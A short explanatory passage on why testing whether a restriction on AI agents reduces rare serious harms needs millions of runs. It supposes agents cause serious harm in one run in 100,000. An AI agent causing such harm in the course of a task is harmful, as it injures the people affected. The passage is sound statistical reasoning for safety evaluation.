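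Testing whether a restriction reduces rare failures would require a very large study. Suppose agents cause serious harm in one run in 100,000, and a restriction halves that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need nearly five million runs with the restriction and as many without it.
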